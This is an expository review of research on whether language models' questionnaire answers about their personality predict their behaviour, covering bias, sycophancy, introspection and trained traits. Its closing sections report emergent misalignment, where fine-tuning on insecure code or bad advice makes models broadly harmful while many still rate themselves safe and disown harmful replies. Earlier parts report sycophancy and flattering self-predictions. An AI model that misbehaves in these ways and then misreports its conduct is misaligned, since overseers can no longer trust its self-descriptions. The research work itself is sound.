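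The failure to predict the ranking is better evidence than the mismatch on impulsiveness, because the midpoint of a rating scale has no natural equivalent in a set of scenarios, and the researchers had selected scenarios that divided people. Random variation in the advice is unlikely to explain the poor match, because a model typically gave the same recommendation more than 90 per cent of the time, even when people were evenly split. But the researchers made the models choose, and most models hedged when they didn't have to.

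### Prejudice in letters and housing advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, chose behaviour that resembles everyday use. They gave 17 models published tests of sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores of 16 of them with three kinds of output:

| Test | Behaviour | Sign of the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | More gender-stereotyped wording |
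| Racism | Neighbourhood recommendations for Black and white users in ten US cities | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users |
| Morality | Advice on everyday dilemmas | Advice that upholds the value in question, such as loyalty |

Scores on the different tests correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But test scores correlated only weakly or negatively with behaviour. The correlation was negative for both sexism and racism, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to show more bias in their letters and recommendations.

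Model size could produce this reversal for racism. A very small model may not have learned which neighbourhoods are wealthy, in which case it can't steer people by race, whatever its answers on the test. Gemma 3 1B's recommendations for Black and white users differed by only 0.01 on an index of neighbourhood advantage, compared with 2.89 for Llama 3.3 70B. A larger model is also more likely to have learned the approved answer to a question about racism. Consistent with this, Jung and colleagues report that larger models within a family tended to score lower on the test and show more bias in their recommendations. Even if model size explains the reversal, the low test score would still mislead a developer.

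The measure of sexism has a more basic flaw. It counts words from several lists, including one of "communal" words such as "warm" and "caring", which people use more often in letters about women. That list also contains "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter about a woman will usually count as more communal than an otherwise identical letter about a man. The result for sexism is weak evidence about the questionnaire until someone repeats the count without pronouns.

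### A questionnaire written for chatbots

These mismatches could arise because the questionnaires measure human traits, while models might have stable dispositions of their own that words like "agreeable" don't capture. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this possibility in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) by writing 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Because the items were new, no model could have memorised them or their scoring key.

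The 25 models came from 17 developers and included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each answered every item 30 times in separate conversations. Of the 300 items, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with, and the other 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that fitted them best.

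| Factor | Statements | Cronbach's alpha | What raters later looked for in the model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 0.97 | Responding to the user's specific situation |
| Deference | 26 | 0.97 | Deferring to the user instead of offering a judgement |
| Guardedness | 16 | 0.94 | Holding back from fully engaging with the request |
| Boldness | 10 | 0.93 | Taking an original approach |
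| Verbosity | 19 | 0.94 | Giving more information than the user asked for |

To check that the factors were stable, Contreras analysed the first 15 runs and the last 15 separately. The loadings were almost the same, with a similarity of at least 0.957 for every factor, where 1 is a perfect match. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so this shows that those models answered consistently but not that other models would produce the same factors. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the similarity for verbosity fell to 0.611. The five-factor model also fitted the answers to the 100 statements poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.65 at best, against a planned minimum of 0.90. A shorter version with six statements per factor reached 0.81.

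For the behavioural comparison, each model answered 20 everyday prompts five times, which gave 2,500 responses in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these, and each model's human score is based on a median of 37 ratings. Three language models also rated the 2,500 responses, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings (95% interval) | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected |
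|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.51 | | |

Human and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated only 0.09 on average with the human ratings.

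### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Unreliable ratings make any correlation look weaker than it is. To estimate by how much, Contreras first split each model's ratings into two random halves and correlated the halves across the 25 models. Half the ratings are less reliable than all of them, so if the correlation between the halves is *h*, the reliability of the full set is 2*h* / (1 + *h*). For guardedness, the reliability is 0.62, which corresponds to an *h* of 0.45.

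The highest correlation that anyone could expect to observe is the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together. For guardedness, the self-reports had a reliability of 0.975, so the ceiling is √(0.975 × 0.62), or 0.78. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling estimates what perfectly reliable measures would show:

−0.14 / 0.78 = −0.18

The correction changes little for guardedness, because the observed correlation was close to zero to begin with. For verbosity it raises 0.40 to 0.71.

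The corrected figures are less precise than they look. With 25 models, the interval around a single correlation extends roughly 0.35 to 0.45 in each direction, and a correlation must reach about 0.40 for a standard test to distinguish it from zero. Correcting the ends of the interval for verbosity in the same way gives a range from −0.32 to 1.25, although no correlation can exceed 1. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

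The wide intervals also weaken some of the negative results. If we treat the reliability estimates as exact, the upper end of the corrected interval is about 0.67 for both responsiveness and boldness, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible for either. For guardedness, the upper end is about 0.21. The average across the five factors is more precise, and the upper end of its uncorrected interval is 0.18. This is just below Mischel's range for people, even though each model's behaviour score covers many responses.

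### Guardedness and verbosity

The mismatch between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings is clearest for guardedness, because raters could plainly see differences between the models. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average (−1.98 standard deviations), but people rated it slightly above average.

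The choice of prompts may partly explain the lack of a positive correlation between self-reports and human ratings. Only four of the 20 prompts were about guardedness, and requests such as restaurant recommendations give little occasion for caution. On those four prompts, the correlation was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. This result rests on only six to nine ratings per model, so it is a reason to run a larger test of guardedness but not evidence that the self-reports are accurate. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation across all the prompts, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error.

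Verbosity is the only factor with some evidence that self-reports match behaviour. When Contreras analysed each prompt separately, self-reported verbosity correlated positively with human ratings on 13 of the 20 prompts (*p* = 0.008). But it was only weakly related to how many words a model wrote (0.12), and more closely related to how often the model offered further help, with phrases such as "let me know" (0.35). The self-reports may partly reflect how often models add extras like these, rather than how long their answers are.

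### When other models judge the behaviour

Researchers often use language models to rate behaviour because human raters are slow and expensive. For responsiveness, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only model judges could have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

Part of the difference comes from noise in the human ratings, which covered far fewer responses, but correcting for this raises the correlation with those ratings only from 0.18 to 0.26. Superficial features of the text don't seem to explain the gap. When Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation with the judges rose to 0.67. The judges and the models that describe themselves may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

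The evidence for such a shared idea is still weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was significant (*p* = 0.042), but it would not have been after correcting for tests of all five factors. Contreras also tested whether a single quality could explain all three sets of scores. If it could, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, about 0.31 (0.53 × 0.59). The observed 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

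Model judges show a clearer bias when they rate verbosity. Their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so they were close to measuring length alone. A study that uses model judges therefore needs human ratings of at least some of the same responses.

### Contradictory items that score the same way

The new questionnaire's items may partly explain why it was so consistent yet predicted so little. A model raises its responsiveness score by disagreeing with both "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" and "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated". These statements are nearly opposites, so a model that answered by content would tend to accept one and reject the other.

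The same problem affects whole scales. All 29 responsiveness items and all 26 deference items give more points for disagreement, while all the guardedness and boldness items give more points for agreement. A model that agreed with everything would look bold, guarded, unresponsive and not at all deferential. Contreras had worded about half the items for each original topic so that disagreement earned more points, but the factor analysis regrouped the items and undid this balance.

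Gemma 3 27B may be an example. It had the lowest responsiveness score, 1.49, so its average answer to those 29 statements was 4.51 out of 5 (6 − 1.49). It agreed with nearly all of them, including the contradictory ones.

This looks like the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in human questionnaires, and it could account for much of the high alpha. Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may have inflated the consistency, but reports gaps of at most 0.22 points between forward- and reverse-keyed items within a factor. Such small gaps are little reassurance when both kinds of item end up scored in the same direction. A balanced version of the questionnaire might predict behaviour better, so the study does not show that every questionnaire written for models will fail.

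### Consistency without memory or a matching disposition

The models described themselves consistently on items written after they were trained, so a consistent profile doesn't require memorised items. It doesn't seem to require a matching disposition either, because models with very stable self-reports on guardedness did not behave accordingly. Response bias or a self-description learned in post-training could produce that consistency. The models' training data probably included a great deal about chatbots that refuse too much or talk too long, so they could have learned how a good assistant would answer without seeing these particular items.

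This doesn't rule out memory as a cause of the scores on published questionnaires. A model could answer new items from a general self-description and still answer the Big Five Inventory partly from memory.

The results are still consistent with models having dispositions. People and model judges agreed about which models were more guarded, which would be unlikely if the models' behaviour were random. The models in the advice study were even more predictable, giving nearly the same recommendation every time. But the results show no link between these tendencies and the models' general descriptions of themselves.

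Even the self-descriptions depended on how Contreras asked for them. When the 60 scenario items covered the same topics as the agree-or-disagree statements, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07. General statements may be part of the problem. One guardedness item is about being cautious when someone could misuse a request, but it leaves out what the request is and who is making it. A model's answer could reflect requests about dangerous chemistry, while the raters saw it respond to far more ordinary ones. A question about a specific intention would make this mismatch less likely.

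## Asking about one specific behaviour, in the same or a separate conversation

Psychologists predict people's behaviour better by asking about a particular act than about a broad trait. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 11 models. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that models' self-reports can match their behaviour, but the match often disappears when the earlier answers aren't in the model's context.

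### Questions about a single act

The questions follow the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the best predictor of what people will do is what they intend to do. Their intention depends on whether they think it is a good idea (attitude), whether they feel others expect it of them (subjective norm) and whether they think they can do it (perceived behavioural control).

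Each item specifies a target, an action, a context and a time. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, well above the range of correlations Mischel reported for broad traits.

One of the tasks is the card game from *The Personality Illusion*. An item for this task begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and then names the game and the next 20 rounds. The Big Five Inventory has no items this specific. The researchers expected neuroticism to correlate with caution in the game, and one of the inventory's neuroticism items is "I see myself as someone who worries a lot".

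For each task, Kocielnik and colleagues wrote questions about two policies that the model might follow:

| Task | Policies in the questions | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Avoid losses, or seek gains | Cards turned over per round |
| Sycophancy | Judge independently, or defer to the user when uncertain | How often the model changes its answer to a moral dilemma to agree with the user |
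| Honesty | Report calibrated confidence, or keep confidence stable | How well confidence matches accuracy, and whether it changes when the model rates the same answer again |
| Word association | Sort words without bias, or sort them quickly and intuitively | How stereotyped the pairings of words and social groups are |

All four tasks adapt well-known experiments, so the models may have read about the usual results.

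### What varies, and what a correlation means

Kocielnik and colleagues compared the specific questions with the Big Five Inventory. They also compared giving the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, where the model could see its answers while it did the task, with giving the task in a fresh conversation. They never told the models to act in line with their answers.

The researchers needed varied runs of the same model to look for a link within it. They combined three bland system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds into 27 settings. With questions about two policies, this made 54 runs per model and task. They later replaced the settings with 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower.

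Each run measured how strongly the model endorsed a policy and how well its behaviour fitted that policy. A positive correlation across the 54 runs means the behaviour fitted a policy better when the model endorsed it more strongly. As in *The Personality Illusion*, the correlation compares a model with itself, not with other models.

### From one conversation to two

The table shows the average correlation within a model for the specific questions. The honesty figures use the attitude items, and the others use the intention items.

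| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Word association | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, within the range of about 0.25 to 0.50 that psychologists find in people. This average also includes the theory's other main predictors for each task, which usually had weaker correlations than the ones in the table. For sycophancy, for example, the correlation with subjective norm was only 0.19.

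The Big Five Inventory predicted almost nothing. Its best correlations on the same three tasks were 0.06 or 0.07. Only three of 88 correlations were significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

This comparison favoured the specific questions, because only they came in two versions that could make a model's answers and behaviour vary. The Big Five scores barely differed between settings in any repeatable way. When the researchers gave the inventory twice under the same settings, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.10 or less for every trait, which left little repeatable variation that could correlate with behaviour. Personas made the test fairer by raising this correlation to 0.61 for openness. Even then, the only hint of a link with behaviour was between openness and risk-taking (0.21, in the same conversation).

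Separating the conversations removed the link for sycophancy but left most of it for honesty. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link overall. The link fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and rose from 0.38 to 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen3 235B, it fell from 0.72 to −0.14, so a strong link within one conversation did not reliably predict a link across separate ones.

Personas made the self-reports more consistent, raising the correlation between a model's stated intentions in the two kinds of session from 0.53 to 0.67. But they weakened the link between self-reports and behaviour for honesty, and did not restore it in any of the nine models that had lost it. This is a limited test of personas because most of the descriptions, such as those of a discus thrower and a gallery owner, don't indicate how the character handles risk or disagreement.

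### Priming or a shared cause

Kocielnik and colleagues propose two explanations for a link between a model's self-reports and its behaviour. The first is a shared cause, where training may have given the model a tendency that affects both its answers and its actions. This link should persist in a fresh conversation. The second is priming, where questions and answers still in view influence what the model does next. A link that depends on priming should disappear in a fresh conversation because that text is no longer there.

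The average behaviour of the models shows how strong priming can be:

| What came before the task | Gave in to the user (per cent) | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 55 | 8.9 |
| Big Five Inventory | 17 | 13.2 |
| Questions about judging independently | 0 | |
| Questions about deferring | 43 | |
| Questions about avoiding losses | | 8.1 |
| Questions about seeking gains | | 18.9 |

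A developer who tested models for sycophancy right after asking them about independent judgement would see none, although the same models gave in more than half the time when they weren't given a questionnaire first. Even the Big Five Inventory changed both behaviours a lot, though it doesn't mention dilemmas or cards.

To tell the two explanations apart, Kocielnik and colleagues also checked whether the models' self-reports or their behaviour had changed between the two kinds of session. They correlated each model's self-reports in one kind of session with its self-reports in the other, then did the same for its behaviour.

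| Task | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Word association | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Card game | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.59 | −0.02 |

For sycophancy, the models described themselves in much the same way in both sessions but behaved differently, as would be expected if the questionnaire primed their behaviour. For word association, their behaviour hardly depended on the questionnaire, so something outside the conversation must have produced it.

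The behavioural figures probably reflect large shifts between the two policies more than small differences between runs. Qwen3 235B, whose figure for sycophancy was −0.96, almost never gave in after the questionnaire but nearly always did in a fresh conversation, so its behaviour switched from fitting one policy to fitting the other. A figure near 1 therefore suggests that a model's behaviour fitted the same policy in both settings, even if the model did not reproduce finer differences.

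### The questions or the answers

A single conversation contains both the questions, which name a policy, and the model's answers, so either could have caused the priming. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated the effect of the answers in 22 open models. Each conversation contained a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, followed by an answer that Armstrong had inserted as the model's own, and then a different question about the same subject. Changing only the inserted answer from "no" to "yes" moved the probability of a "yes" to the next question by an average of 0.06 to 0.22 in 21 of the models, and by 0.71 in the other.

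The shift was often away from the earlier answer. In one version of Qwen3 4B, the second answer moved in the same direction as the first in 12 per cent of pairs when the model was playing a survey respondent, but in 81 per cent when the prompt called it a helpful assistant. So a model's own answers can influence later ones, but don't reliably make it more consistent.

Questionnaires also affect people, though less strongly. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they would do something made them slightly more likely to do it, by 0.24 standard deviations. In a randomised trial, *The effect of mere-measurement of cognitions on physical activity behavior*, a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior led overweight people to report more physical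 activity three months later, by 0.20 standard deviations. A newer review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, puts the average effect at only 0.06.

People remember the questionnaire, so psychologists can't easily remove this effect. If a model has no memory between conversations, researchers can remove the effect completely by starting a new conversation.

### Why the link is negative for word association

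The correlation of −0.59 could arise without models becoming more biased when they intend to be fair. Suppose a model rates sorting without bias 7 out of 7 and sorting intuitively 3, then pairs the words stereotypically in every run. Its behaviour always fits the policy it endorsed less, so the correlation is negative even though its bias never changes.

Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result to a finding that people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But when the researchers compared matched runs about the two policies, the correlation was slightly positive (0.16), so there is no good evidence that stronger intentions made the bias worse. They also suggest that safety training changed models' statements about bias more than their associations. This would fit the strongly negative correlations for Claude 4.5 Haiku (−0.97) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.95), but other models,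 such as Qwen3 235B (−0.01), showed no such pattern. The researchers did not test the effect of training directly.

They count the negative correlation as a form of coherence because theory predicts it and it persists across conversations. It is coherence only in a statistical sense, since someone who believed the model's stated intention would expect unbiased sorting and get biased sorting.

### Fifty-four runs and two policies

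The same reasoning complicates the positive results. Suppose a model rates independent judgement 6 and deferring 2 in all 27 settings, and never gives in to the user. If behaviour scores 1 when it fits a policy and 0 when it doesn't, the 54 runs fall on two points, (6, 1) and (2, 0), and the correlation is exactly 1, even though the 27 settings add no information beyond a single comparison between the two policies.

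The real data look much like this. In Kocielnik and colleagues' plots, the runs form two clusters, one per policy, for every task except the card game. The correlations therefore mostly show whether a model's behaviour fits the policy it prefers. That is still a kind of match between self-report and behaviour, but the 54 runs provide far less independent evidence than the narrow confidence intervals imply.

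Two clusters will also usually give a significant correlation in one direction or the other, which makes the standard significance test too easy to pass. Kocielnik and colleagues report that 41 of 77 correlations were significant in the direction they expected, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance, but comparing the directions is more informative. Leaving out word association, 33 of the significant correlations were positive and nine were negative. For honesty, 17 were positive and two were negative, which is unlikely to be luck even though each model contributed two correlations. For sycophancy, the split was only nine to six, even with the questionnaire still in view.

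To remove the effect of acquiescence, the researchers also paired runs that had the same settings but different policies. They subtracted one run from the other for both self-reports and behaviour, then correlated the differences. The card game had been the weakest of the three positive results in the same conversation, but it held up best under this control, with its correlation rising to 0.46. The correlation for sycophancy was −0.02.

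For honesty, it was −0.37, but the control doesn't work properly there. Avoiding losses and seeking gains are opposites, but a model can both report calibrated confidence and keep it stable. The two honesty policies also need different measures of behaviour. If most behaviour scores higher on one measure and models prefer the matching policy, the correlation will be positive in any conversation. So although the honesty result is the best candidate for a shared cause, nobody has confirmed it with a clean control.

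It is also far from typical of the 11 models. In separate conversations, the honesty correlation was 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.86 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, but no higher than 0.15 for seven of the others. Kocielnik and colleagues partly attribute the surviving link to differences between models, saying that models that endorse calibrated confidence more are also more reliable. But differences between models cannot explain a correlation within one model. Their direct estimate of the link across models, from the same-conversation runs, was 0.14, with an interval from −0.40 to 0.67.

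### Whether the answer is about this model

Models may give generic answers even to specific questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' answers matched their behaviour poorly even when the test scenarios were built from the questionnaire statements. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked six smaller models and three leading ones to predict how often they would do something specific, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the predictions with measured rates in nine evaluations. They tested the leading models with and without reasoning.

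| Who or what the prediction came from | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

More detail improved the models' predictions, but asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. Its predictions seem to come mostly from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. They were also flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted a rate of harmful behaviour for themselves that was 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general.

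The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model could tell which situations would make it misbehave more, while Kocielnik and colleagues mostly tested which of two policies its behaviour fitted. But the earlier study didn't ask about AI systems in general. A model that endorses calibrated confidence might be repeating what it has learned about good assistants, and its behaviour might match its answer for the same reason that other assistants' behaviour would.

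### Testing one behaviour

To find out whether a model is patient with customers, a researcher could ask how strongly it agrees with the statement "When a customer in a billing chat makes the same mistake for the third time, I will explain it again without sounding annoyed." The model would then handle many such chats, each in a new conversation without the questionnaire, and people would rate its patience.

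The chats should differ in ways that could affect patience, such as how rude the customer is, with a separate question about each kind of customer. If they differ only in sampling temperature, there is very little for the self-report to predict. It also helps to ask about an opposite policy, such as ending the chat after the second mistake, since a model that agrees with both is probably not basing its answers on what the questions say. Asking the same questions about AI assistants in general shows whether the answers contain anything specific to this model.

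Repeating the chats in the same conversation as the questionnaire would show how much the questions change the model's behaviour. This need not be expensive, since Kocielnik and colleagues made about 103,000 calls to the models for about 200 dollars. If the model's questionnaire answers describe it as patient but it is not patient in chats separate from the questionnaire, those chats are the better guide to how it will treat customers.

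## Giving a model a new trait and asking it to describe itself

Researchers testing a finished model rarely know what its training text contained about the model or the questionnaire. They can avoid this problem by training a new tendency into the model, using only examples of the behaviour, and then asking the model to describe itself. If the tendency is arbitrary enough, nobody has written about it, so the model can't be repeating a description from its training text.

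This design excludes memorised answers better than rewording questionnaire items or writing new ones. A model can often still tell which answer to a new item makes a good impression, whereas there is no approved answer to how much an AI system should care about high ceilings.

### Random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters. Each character makes one kind of choice. For example, Macbeth picks between two flats, and Thor between two refrigerators. A character's two options always differ on the same five attributes, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute.

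A character multiplies each attribute's value by its weight, adds up the results and takes the option with the higher total. Here is an invented choice with only two attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Macbeth's weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling height | −60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Natural light | +40 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | | −54 + 32 = −22 | −12 + 12 = 0 |

Macbeth takes flat B, although it is darker and has lower ceilings. A model that relied on common sense would probably pick flat A.

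If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, a single choice of flat B shows only that 0.7*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂ is negative, which is true of many pairs of weights. Fewer pairs fit as the number of choices grows, and logistic regression finds the pair, *b*₁ and *b*₂, that best predicts all the choices together. In this example, it would give flat A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.7*b*₁ + 0.5*b*₂))), and if the model had learned Macbeth's preferences, *b*₁ would be about −1.5 times *b*₂.

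Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices per character, showing the options and the choice but never the weights. The researchers then collected 50 new choices per character and used regression to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute when choosing as a given character, and averaged ten reports.

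| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and reports after extra training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the learned weights. But common sense about flats does not explain the result, because the original models, which had not seen the choices, did little or no better than chance on the same questions. The trained models also couldn't work out the weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations.

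For the last row of the table, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose choices the models had never seen, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence, because a model's general idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would like could shape both its choices and its reports. In people, the highest correlation researchers have observed between reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

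GPT-4o was describing how it chooses as Macbeth, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would describe its habits when it has no assigned role. It also doesn't show that the model examined its own decision-making. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training on the choices may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model later looked up. This matters less if the question is only whether self-report matches behaviour, as long as the stored fact changes when the behaviour does.

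### Risk-taking and other trained habits

Betley, Bao and colleagues had already used this design with a broader tendency in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, without describing the tendency. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the models could then report it with significant accuracy. The training may have let the models base their reports on the tendency itself, or it may only have taught them to call themselves risk-seeking as a side effect.

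Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They trained open models to prefer risky gambles, write insecure code or steer a conversation so that the user says a secret word. Then they asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

Instead of retraining a whole model, they trained an adapter, a small addition to its weights. If *x* is the input to one layer and *W* its original weights, the layer now computes

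*h* = (*W* + *cBA*)*x*

where *c* is a constant and *B* and *A* are the trained parts. In the smallest possible adapter, *A* is a single row of numbers and *B* a single column, so *Ax* is just one number. Whatever the input, this adapter can only add more or less of the same direction, *B*, to the model's internal activity.

The researchers also tried a steering vector, a fixed direction that they add directly to the model's internal activity. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

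| What changed | Risky gambles | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Smallest adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One steering vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Bozoukov and colleagues chose this vector only to make the behaviour in the training examples more probable, but it also changed the self-descriptions. This is a very clear case of behaviour and self-description sharing a cause, and that kind of link persists when the questions and the task are in separate conversations.

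The link may still be shallow, because a push towards the concept of risk could make the word "risk" more likely in any answer, including one about somebody else. Asking the model how much risk other people take would help to rule this out. The researchers also found no sign of a general ability to describe oneself. The directions for gambling and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. When the researchers used a direction from one behaviour to elicit descriptions of the other, only 10 to 22 per cent of the answers were correct.

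### Predicting a single answer

If a model has access to its own tendencies, it should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might be shown the start of a sentence and asked to predict the second character of the text it would add, or shown a business decision and asked whether it would favour the more profitable option.

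Before training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new kinds of task.

| Model whose answers they predicted | Correct when it predicted itself (per cent) | Correct when the other model predicted it (per cent) |
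|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |

More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without retraining it to predict itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, a shift that a stored description of the old behaviour would not produce.

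Models may not need much self-knowledge to produce these results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the possibility that a model predicts itself better than another model does only because the two differ in their training data or in how they learn. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally, for example "Fuji", and then reports the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write.

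The task closest to a personality trait was predicting whether a model would abandon its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama lost its advantage on this task. It predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for GPT-4o, which had been trained on Llama's behaviour.

### Models that learn to be harmful

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can also make it behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples don't describe the model's character, so researchers can test whether its descriptions of itself reflect the change.

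In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 false answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, another model rated the most harmful of ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts, and the trained models rated themselves in four formats. All scores run from 0 to 1.

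| Stage of training | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | Near 0 |
| False trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Retrained on correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. That is a much stronger match between self-report and behaviour than ordinary models show, but the versions differed from one another far more than ordinary models do, and all of them came from three original models.

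Relying on the self-ratings alone is risky, because the retrained trivia models' self-ratings fell most of the way back to zero while their replies remained fairly harmful. Most of this gap came from the two smaller sizes, as the full GPT-4.1 returned to 0.18.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that the match also depends on the training data. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material, then showed it descriptions of a safe and a harmful AI system and asked which system it resembled more.

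| Training data | Chose the harmful system (per cent) | Questions with a harmful reply in ten attempts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100 | 87–93 |
| Insecure code | 0 | 65 |
| Bad security advice | 0 | 97 |
| Bad legal advice | 0 | 92 |

The models in the last three rows were often as harmful as the others, but they identified with the safe system every time. They also disowned some of their own replies. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code model one of its replies next to an alternative, it identified 97 per cent of its harmless replies as its own but only 14 per cent of its most harmful ones. The model trained on financial advice identified 99 per cent of its most harmful replies as its own.

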